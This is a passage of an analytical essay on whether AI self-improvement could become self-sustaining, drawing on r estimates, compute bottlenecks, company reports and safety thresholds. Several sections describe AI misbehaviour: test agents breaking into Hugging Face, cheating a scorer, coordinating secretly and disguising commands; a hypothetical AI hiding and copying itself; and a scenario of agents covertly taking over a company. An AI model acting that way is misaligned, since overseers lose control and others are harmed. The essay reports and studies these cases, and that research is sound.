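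Progress also continues when r is below 1, although each doubling takes longer than the last. A neutron can cause only one fission, so a chain reaction dies out unless each fission leads to at least one more on average. AI software, by contrast, can keep making discoveries. With r at 0.8, its quality eventually grows as the fourth power of time, so it becomes about 16 times as good whenever the elapsed time doubles.

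Eth and Davidson call this outcome a "fizzle", but it could be much more dramatic than the name suggests. In one of their examples, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The software doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they compare to five years of progress at the early 2025 rate. A system with an r of 1.2 whose first doubling takes a year would need about two years and eight months to double three times. Its growth is mathematically explosive, but for several years the system that fizzles would be far more dangerous.

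The threshold in r therefore matters only if the systems on either side of it have quite different values of r, or if the process can continue for a very long time. The model also starts when AI already does all of the research, so it can't show whether the change from human to AI research would be sudden.

A reader of the 2021 debate raised a more basic objection to comparing self-improving AI to a nuclear pile. A pile has two variables, the arrangement of its material and the number of neutrons. The arrangement determines the multiplication factor k, and the neutrons multiply without adding uranium or moving the rods, so Fermi could choose k and then watch the reaction. The simplest model of self-improving AI has only one variable, intelligence, which both produces the improvements and is improved by them, so nobody can set its multiplication factor separately.

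This difference could make AI either safer or more dangerous. Each doubling of a pile's reaction takes the same time when k is fixed above 1, while an AI's doublings get shorter when r is above 1, as if the neutrons in a pile were steadily adding more uranium. But the one-variable model has no point at which an inert system suddenly becomes active. If r is the same throughout, growth speeds up or slows down from wherever it starts.

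The reader suggested fire as a better comparison. Burning wood gives off heat, which keeps it burning. Below a certain temperature, the wood loses heat faster than it produces it and goes out. Above that temperature, it burns by itself. This threshold in a single variable exists only because wood loses heat, and an AI doesn't normally lose research ability over time. An AI would have an ignition point only if a system below some level of ability could contribute almost nothing to research and one slightly above it could contribute a great deal. That is possible, but it is a separate claim about how research works, which the equation for r doesn't support.

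### How long each round takes

How fast something grows depends on the length of each generation as well as the multiplication factor. A savings account that pays 2 percent a year multiplies its balance by 1.02 each year, a higher factor than Chicago Pile-1's. The chain reaction in the pile grew much faster because its generations lasted a fraction of a second.

Ord thinks models of self-improving AI have neglected this generation time, the time it takes an improvement to feed back into further research. Equations like the one for r treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. But an AI may have to design a successor and train it for months before putting it to work.

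Ord shows that when generations have a fixed length, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Only a limited number of generations can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each system squares the ability of the one before, ability goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four generations.

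Ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement get shorter quickly enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series takes four years. But if the rounds took one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and ability would be finite on every date.

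Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for a round can fall to zero. Some improvements to AI take years, such as those that require new machines for making chips. Training a better model takes months. An AI may be able to rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but Ord expects such changes to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves. So he expects growth to speed up while the rounds get shorter, settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off as the AI approaches its limits.

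A minimum length for each round would not necessarily make the process safe. Suppose every round improves an AI by 10 percent, the first takes 100 days, and each later round takes 10 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one day. The rounds reach this minimum after about 990 days, when the AI is about 66 times as capable as at the start. From then on it improves by 10 percent a day, doubling in capability roughly once a week. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because a decade of progress would happen every year.

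Long rounds could still give people time to react, as delayed neutrons did for Fermi. If every significant improvement required a training run lasting several months, people could test the new system and decide whether to continue. A developer could lose that time, even without a large increase in returns, if improvements that need no retraining became enough to sustain growth on their own. This would be the equivalent of prompt criticality. Yudkowsky's 2013 report also considered a "prompt critical" AI, which might, for instance, grow by taking over more computers.

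Ord doubts that we could measure the approach to an intelligence explosion as well as physicists measured Chicago Pile-1's approach to criticality. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that. In the usual economic model, if the growth rate keeps rising like this, ability becomes infinite by a particular date. Ord shows that the growth rate can also keep rising forever without ability ever becoming infinite. A few measurements can't distinguish between these two cases unless somebody already knows what kind of curve the growth follows.

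Fermi could extend his curve to the critical layer because he knew from physics that it would reach zero there. Nobody has a comparable law for AI research, and available measurements of AI ability are far less precise than a count of neutrons. Ord still counts rising returns as some evidence that an explosion is under way, but he would also watch how fast the returns are changing and how much shorter the rounds can get. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, especially the main stages of training.

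## How close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration

If AI did all AI research, the returns parameter r would determine whether progress sped up or slowed down. Nobody can observe r in that situation yet, so Eth and Davidson estimated it from research done by people. They compared how fast a field's software became more efficient with how fast the cumulative research effort behind it grew. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and cumulative research effort doubles every 12 or 13, r is about 1.4.

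Those figures roughly fit image recognition, which they considered the most relevant of the fields with a full analysis. Epoch AI had estimated how much less compute it took each year to train a program to the same accuracy. It estimated research effort by counting the researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
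| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning with limited resources | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson calculated the last estimate themselves and had little confidence in it. The median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. But close to half of the families barely improved.

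Only the chess estimate is below 1, but all the figures are imperfect proxies. The image recognition estimate is based on the compute needed to train a system, but an AI workforce grows when each copy needs less compute to run. Counting authors also gives a student writing a first paper the same weight as a researcher at a leading laboratory.

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate for two reasons. First, developers also improve a model after its main training, for instance with better prompts and tools, and these gains multiply those from better training methods. Anthropic had informally estimated that the two kinds of improvement were about equally fast, so counting both might double r. Second, counting new abilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss, might double it again. These adjustments gave them a range of 1 to 4. Both doublings are guesses, though, and without them the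 range for image recognition extends from below 1 to above it.

They also doubt that software is close to the limit that will eventually force r down. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and age 30. Training the largest AI systems of early 2025 took nearly a hundred times as many. Training efficiency could therefore double six or seven more times before AI systems learned as efficiently as a person.

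### Experiments and the supply of compute

The historical estimates come from decades in which researchers had more compute every year. An AI workforce that had only existing processors might not be able to run enough experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. According to Eth and Davidson, a company with enough compute to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But if each copy has to wait for processors to test its ideas, most of the copies may add very little.

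Which side of the dispute is right depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A restaurant with one oven gains little from hiring a hundred more cooks, so the elasticity between cooks and ovens is low. It would be high if the cooks could make equally good meals without an oven.

Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally at the start, and that AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while the number of experiments stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research goes about 266 times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, it goes about 32 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, the speed is

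2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E)

where L is labour and E is the number of experiments, both set to 1 at the start. A thousand times the labour then doesn't quite double the speed, and no further amount of labour can take it past double.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an experiment of a given size needs half as much, the same processors can run twice as many, so E doubles. In the formula, that raises the limit from 2 to 4. Progress could then continue on fixed hardware even if labour were a poor substitute for experiments.

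This reply works only if experiments of the old size are still worth running. If researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the frontier, and developers use each gain in efficiency to make those models more capable, the number of useful experiments may not grow. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem, but point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also expect AI researchers to catch more mistakes before an experiment starts and to stop unpromising ones sooner.

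Small experiments may miss much of what improves large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better training methods have brought gains of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some past software progress may therefore have depended on growing compute, because researchers kept finding easy improvements at each new scale. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. They estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if people did nothing to slow it down.

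The only direct estimates of the elasticity conflict. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), examined how four AI companies had divided their resources between staff and compute as the relative costs changed. Labour could readily replace compute in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of leading models. The 2026 paper, which both later co-wrote with Cunningham, calls these results inconclusive and suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

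### A calculation for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether AI research is already sustaining its own acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. Their condition resembles r > 1, but it can hold while people still do much of the work.

One way to judge whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration is to trace a single improvement around a loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model makes research more productive, and the research finds better algorithms. Each step has a strength, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three strengths is greater than 1.

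1. For the return to research, they note that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They therefore assume that 1 percent more effort eventually brings 1 percent more efficiency.
2. For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points, so a single point takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency.
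3. For the effect of capability on research, they had almost no data. They therefore calculated how large it would have to be.

For AI research to sustain its own acceleration, each additional ECI point must make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

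To compare this with what has happened, they took the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point. Meeting the condition throughout would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

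Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure is self-reported, concerns Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and is very likely too high. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, surveyed technical workers in early 2026, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These gains would amount to only 2 to 4 percent per point.

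However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the benefit of each additional point had risen steadily from zero, the benefit of the latest one would be about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. So even if the loop was too weak on average over the whole period, it may be strong enough now.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithms became ten times as efficient each year instead of three. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the fourfold gain is enough. They also report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If that has made total research effort grow ninefold a year, while efficiency has grown only threefold, the threshold rises to about 31 percent.

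Two of the nine authors work at METR. In a note on the research, METR (2026) describes the choice of numbers as very loose and intended as a first draft. It also says the authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more processors and researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this second feedback loop. In one simulation, AI did all software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough. But processors take time to make, so this growth would give people more warning than a loop that needed only better software.

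### What AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much of their research is done by AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, for work done without AI, to 5, for work done without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

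Anthropic calculated these figures from its own records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work. The rise since February is large enough that it probably reflects a real change. The exact percentage is less informative, because another company could divide its work into different tasks and get a very different number.

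OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, with people directing it and setting priorities, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

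Public tests show clear progress on parts of AI research. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

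It is much harder to tell how much this speeds up research as a whole. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but writing more code doesn't necessarily make a program better. People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the main constraint.

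Asking engineers how much AI helps them is not very reliable either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, mentions the difficulty of getting accurate answers from such surveys. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The experiment shows that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, but AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how much they help now.

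### The work that people still do

Even an accurate measure of automation would not show whether AI research had passed criticality. Suppose AI could do 26 percent of the work instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed. The whole job would take 74 percent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. It depends only on the share of the work that people still do:

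| Share AI does instantly | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Claude's 26 percent does not amount to even this much automation, because people still supervise the work. But when AI takes over most tasks, researchers can move to the ones that remain. Eth and Davidson point out that once AI does 95 percent of the tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into each of the others. Research could therefore become many times faster well before AI can do all of it. METR's review criticised Anthropic's risk argument for overlooking this possibility.

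If people always have to do the last 5 percent of the work, research can reach at most 20 times its old speed, however capable the AI becomes, and progress will slow down again as good ideas get harder to find. For the acceleration to sustain itself, as in a chain reaction, each improvement in AI has to further reduce the human share or make the remaining work easier. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while people keep control of the direction. By the same arithmetic, people could do no more than 1 percent of the original work in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second.

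The remaining bottleneck could be a part of the training process rather than a person. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half of the cost and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. AI research would then progress in a burst and stop until AI could improve the other part too. They think such bursts are likely, because AI can more easily improve things it can test quickly, such as the speed of a program, than the basic design of a model. They also warn that AI might become much better at this kind of research without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

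Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the loop from the amount of automation. He defines a reproduction number as

χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Improvements build on themselves when the reproduction number is above 1. Suppose a better model could make research 12 percent more productive, but half of that benefit is lost because reviewers can't keep up, leaving 6 percent. If further progress has also become 5 percent harder, the reproduction number is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. If only a third of the benefit survives, the number falls to 0.8, even though the AI is just as capable and does just as much of the work.

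At least in Burtsev's simplest model, a company can speed up progress by hiring more people or buying more processors without changing the reproduction number. The speed of progress therefore doesn't prove whether research has passed the threshold. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between one model and the next, the effect of an improvement would take almost two years to double. Anyone watching benchmark scores could easily mistake such slow growth for ordinary progress.

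Forecasts of what AI will be able to do differ from forecasts of how fast it will progress. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. More than 20 researchers wrote in September that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. On speed, METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, in 2025 whether the growth rate of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more processors, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

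### Thresholds in company safety policies

The leading AI companies have written policies on what to do if AI greatly speeds up their research. The policies define thresholds by how much work AI can do or how fast progress becomes, and none uses a multiplication factor.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of AI research capability. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. A model is "Critical" if it is a better AI research scientist than any human, or if it leads to improvements as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then stop further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

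Anthropic's 2025 policy set its lower threshold at a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. The company would then have to strengthen security and explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. The higher threshold was two years of progress in one year, measured at the average speed of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. If it was crossed, Anthropic would need security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and began publishing risk reports. It has since reported no sustained doubling of the speed of progress that it could attribute to AI.

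Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can replace any team of the company's AI researchers at a similar cost. The framework calls for stronger protection against theft at both thresholds. Eth and Davidson had suggested that companies agree not to exceed a fixed speed, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, without specific precautions, including an outside body that must approve the most important decisions.

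Thresholds based on speed make sense for safety, since faster progress leaves people less time to react whether or not it can sustain itself. But a company usually finds out that the pace of progress has doubled only after the fact. By then, the company may already be using the AI systems that caused the speedup to build their successors.

Each company also mostly decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the evidence and advises the company's leaders. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's reasoning, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. Much of the information outsiders would need is still private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of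 their research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers, although the strength of the loop depends on that share.

Checking companies one at a time could also miss the kind of industry-wide chain reaction that Hanson's argument allows for. Suppose, in Burtsev's model, that every 100 improvements at either of two companies lead to 70 more at the same company and 40 at the other, whose staff read its papers and use its tools. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 110 new improvements for every 100 old ones.

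## Whether one marker can be passed without the others

The evidence that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration is reassuring only if a dangerous system has to pass the criticality marker. Yudkowsky joins the markers with "and/or", so he is not committed to that requirement. Systems with only one of the markers give some idea of what each contributes.

### One marker at a time

AlphaZero scales with compute, because its tree search finds better moves when it runs longer. It also improves itself in a small way, since the games it plays train the network it uses in later games, but this only makes it play better. With a hundred times as many processors, its knowledge would still be limited to board games, so it would be harmless.

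It is harmless because of its subject, though, and other narrow systems have more worrying subjects. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two AI models of genomes, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to help design complete viruses. Sixteen of the designs infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. The article notes that a relatively small model can do this kind of work, whereas general AI has improved through massive compute. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that these viruses infect bacteria, not people. A similar model that could design human viruses would still need somebody with a laboratory and bad intentions to use it, but it could then be very dangerous without passing any of the three markers.

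Humans have the core of generality, if there is one, but they cannot grow a brain a hundred times as large or copy a trained one in an afternoon. People can do terrible things, yet no individual has taken over the world. One reader of Yudkowsky's September 2021 Q&A thought that even a large group of general minds would probably fail, and doubted that Russia could take over the world if it tried, even with its weapons, infrastructure and thousands of geniuses. Another reader replied that the conquistadors won even while fighting one another, so the defenders in such a struggle may be weaker than they look. But the conquistadors also had local allies, and smallpox happened to help them, so their conquests are a poor test of what intelligence alone can do.

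Yudkowsky thought that people can't set off runaway self-improvement mainly because they can't copy and edit their own minds. Anyone can copy and edit software, so people's failure to do this is little reassurance that an AI of equal ability couldn't.

The third case is a system that does only AI research. It might keep finding better ways to train models while knowing no chemistry and being unable to write a persuasive letter. Such a system could pass criticality and still be unable to harm anybody directly. The danger would come from the systems it builds. Unlike AlphaZero's loop, which can only produce a better game player, AI research can produce a system with all the skills the researcher lacks.

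Yudkowsky would probably doubt that such a narrow researcher could exist, because he thinks that science, planning and manipulating people rely on much the same mechanisms. Cunningham and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, at least for the parts of research that AI can test quickly. The systems that now do AI research are language models, which already contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry and persuasion, so one that passed criticality would not be narrow in the way this case requires.

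### The three-step story

In the story that Yudkowsky told in his commentary on Christiano's essay, the markers arrive in sequence:

1. Somebody puts together the parts of a general intelligence.
2. The builders add a hundred times as many processors, which makes the AI far larger and faster.
3. The AI has more brainpower than went into designing it, so it designs a substantially smarter one.

Without core generality, the builders would have a larger AlphaZero. With generality but no scaling with compute, they would have something like a person in a box, who would need at least as long as the original designers to repeat their work. With both but no criticality, they would still have a mind much bigger and faster than any human one, which could be dangerous even if it never designed a successor. Scaling with compute therefore accounts for most of the danger. It would also leave people the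 least time to react, provided that the builders could enlarge the system by adding processors rather than spending months training a new one.

The third step depends on how much thinking went into the original design. Suppose 200 people worked on it for three years, or 600 person-years. Nobody knows how many people's work a brain a hundred times the size of a human one could do. If it can do the work of a hundred people at ordinary speed, it will take six years to match the team's effort. If it also thinks ten times as fast, it will take about seven months.

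But as Hanson would point out, the team built on transformers, processors, programming tools and thousands of published ideas. If the whole field had put in 100,000 person-years, the faster AI would need a century to match that. The AI doesn't have to repeat all this work, since it can read everything the field has published. But another 600 person-years may not bring as large an improvement as the last 600 did, because the easy ideas may be gone and many of the remaining ones may need experiments that take time however fast the AI thinks.

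### A different order, or a long wait

In the same commentary, Yudkowsky told another story in which the markers come in nearly the opposite order. DeepMind is using an AI in a dozen internal experiments, where it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The company applies the AI's next generation to itself, and the result is substantially better at rebuilding AIs. The excited staff give it ten times as much processing time while they debate whether to alert somebody outside. They decide against it, and only afterwards the AI builds something deeply general. The new system realises there are people it should hide from, sets up a secret version of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals more processors.

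In this scenario, self-improvement starts first, more compute speeds it up, and core generality comes last. AI development since 2021 looks more like this than the three-step scenario. Companies made their models much larger and then used them for AI research, while nobody has shown that any of the models has core generality.

The order changes what developers can learn in time. In the three-step story, general AI is still small when it first exists, so a careful developer could stop there and study it. In the second order, the first deeply general system is already large and good at AI research. Developers would have more time beforehand and plenty of AI systems that help build other AI systems, but they couldn't learn from those how a deeply general one behaves. One advantage of the second order is that a company that has already spent most of what it can afford on processors can't quickly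 add a hundred times as many.

Long gaps between the steps would mostly support Christiano's case. If years passed between the first general AI and one with a hundred times the compute, companies would build and sell many of the systems in between. If years passed between the second and third steps, the world would have AI somewhat above human level without runaway self-improvement, which Yudkowsky came to think plausible. The third step might never come if, as one participant in the September Q&A suspected, present learning methods are already close to the best possible. An AI that read its own code would then find only marginal improvements.

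Christiano described one exception, in which he thought a sudden takeoff very likely. If people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started using it, the AI would have kept improving in the meantime, so its full effect on research would arrive all at once. A gap of several years therefore makes the next step less abrupt only if people use the intermediate systems during those years.

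### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

Three outside researchers then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to find out what the agents had been doing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an attack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents were on the board, all in test environments that should have kept them apart, and that 700 joined the attack. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on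 the whole test, and they spent the following days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it.

Cotra gives more detail in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had expected that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else.

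Scaling with compute contributed to this in its simplest form, which is running many copies of an agent at once. The copies cooperated, and this probably made them much more effective than a single agent would have been. It is as hard to say whether they had a core of generality as it is for any present system. Criticality contributed little, because the agents used their research to cheat rather than to build better AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates GPT-5.6 Sol below the lower of the company's two thresholds for AI self-improvement. That rating does not cover the unreleased model, which may have come closer to the threshold.

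### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Developers' findings on biological and chemical weapons support the same conclusion. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of capability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity makes new kinds of weapon hard to develop.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups to do harm. It also found Mythos 5 well below its own engineers at AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, came to the same conclusions in September. The company raised its estimate of the risk that the model might act against its makers'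 wishes from very low to low because of incidents during hacking tests, but did not change its assessment of the risk from automated AI research.

Outsiders can't easily check the judgement about CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic develop new tests with other organisations and let them make independent assessments. But if Anthropic is wrong, Mythos 5.1 is more dangerous than the company believes but no closer to criticality, which would strengthen the case against criticality as a necessary marker.

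OpenAI's products show that a system's danger can change without a change in any of the three markers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI offers only to approved biology organisations. It has exactly the same parameters as Astra but refuses fewer questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent of the questions and got 78.3 percent right, compared with 29.2 percent and 63.3 percent for Astra.

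Some evidence suggests that a missing core still limits these systems. OpenAI asked two leading experts on pandemics to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, using a version without safeguards and only short, open-ended requests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new. Yudkowsky would expect roughly this of a system built from shallow patterns. But the experts were imitating somebody with no specialised knowledge, so the test shows little about what a skilled biologist could do with the same model.

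A person who misuses an AI supplies much of what it lacks, such as judgement, a laboratory and a motive. The person has general ability and the model has extensive knowledge, so together they may be dangerous when neither would be alone. The known risk so far also comes from this kind of misuse. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

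### Losing control of the world

Yudkowsky could reply that he proposed the markers to explain how an AI might end the world, and that a break-in at one company falls far short of that. Even a terrible attack with a biological weapon would probably leave people in charge afterwards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. It tracks biological and chemical, hacking, and self-improvement abilities separately, and connects only self-improvement with human control.

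This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the 2026 findings refute him. The findings show that a system can do serious harm, or help someone else do it, without being known to have passed criticality, but not that it could take control from people.

Yet one of Yudkowsky's examples suggests that losing control doesn't require runaway self-improvement either. In the September Q&A, he said that an AGI could in principle be superhuman at designing proteins and microscopic machines, be worse than people at manipulation, and leave its own design alone. He thought that a system which built such machines for its operators would give them enough power to save the world. An AI with the same skill and worse aims would presumably have enough power to destroy it. Although he thought any AI this capable could very likely improve itself explosively unless it accepted its makers' limits, it would already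 be dangerous before it tried.

Cotra describes a slower route. In late August, she thought that within six months AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The company would keep training better models, and the agents could win those models over and use them to weaken the company's security. As people handed over more of the company's work, and governments came to depend on its systems, the agents could gain real power. She wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt like more than halfway to a full takeover.

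That remark is an impression, not an estimate of probability. Each stage of her story could also fail. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and a later group would have to stay hidden for much longer, from a company that now knows what to look for. Still, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to fix this.

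In Cotra's story, people do most of the work of improving AI, at least at first. The agents only need to survive until better models arrive. AI research might well become self-sustaining as the company hands more of it to AI, but by then the agents could already be too established to remove. A multiplication factor below 1 would not have prevented this. The agents would need to be competent at many things, including hacking, planning and deceiving people. It is much less clear whether they would need the deep generality that Yudkowsky has in mind or could manage with a great many shallow patterns.

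## What AI development since 2021 shows about earlier systems

Yudkowsky proposed the markers to explain how a world-ending AI could arrive without a large and profitable precursor. Five years later, the AI industry is enormous and no AI has ended the world. Both men had expected an AI industry to come first, so its existence alone doesn't settle their argument. But what they said in 2021 about how it would grow is detailed enough to compare with what happened.

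| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and revenue | Trillions of dollars before the end | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
| Coding assistants | Steady improvement, with Codex earning under $10 million a year at first and then doubling yearly | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him much |
| Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips | Its markup shrinks and its shares lag behind those of other AI companies | No prediction |
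| AI research | AI automates it gradually | AI doing all of it sounds like something after the end of the world |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8 percent | At least 16 percent |

Apart from the Olympiad forecast, none of these predictions has a firm date. Yudkowsky and Christiano were describing the run-up to an event that neither could date, so a prediction that hasn't come true may still do so. Christiano did say that he would have been wrong if AI was building a shell of solar collectors around the sun in 2025, but not if things just felt crazy.

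### Investment and revenue

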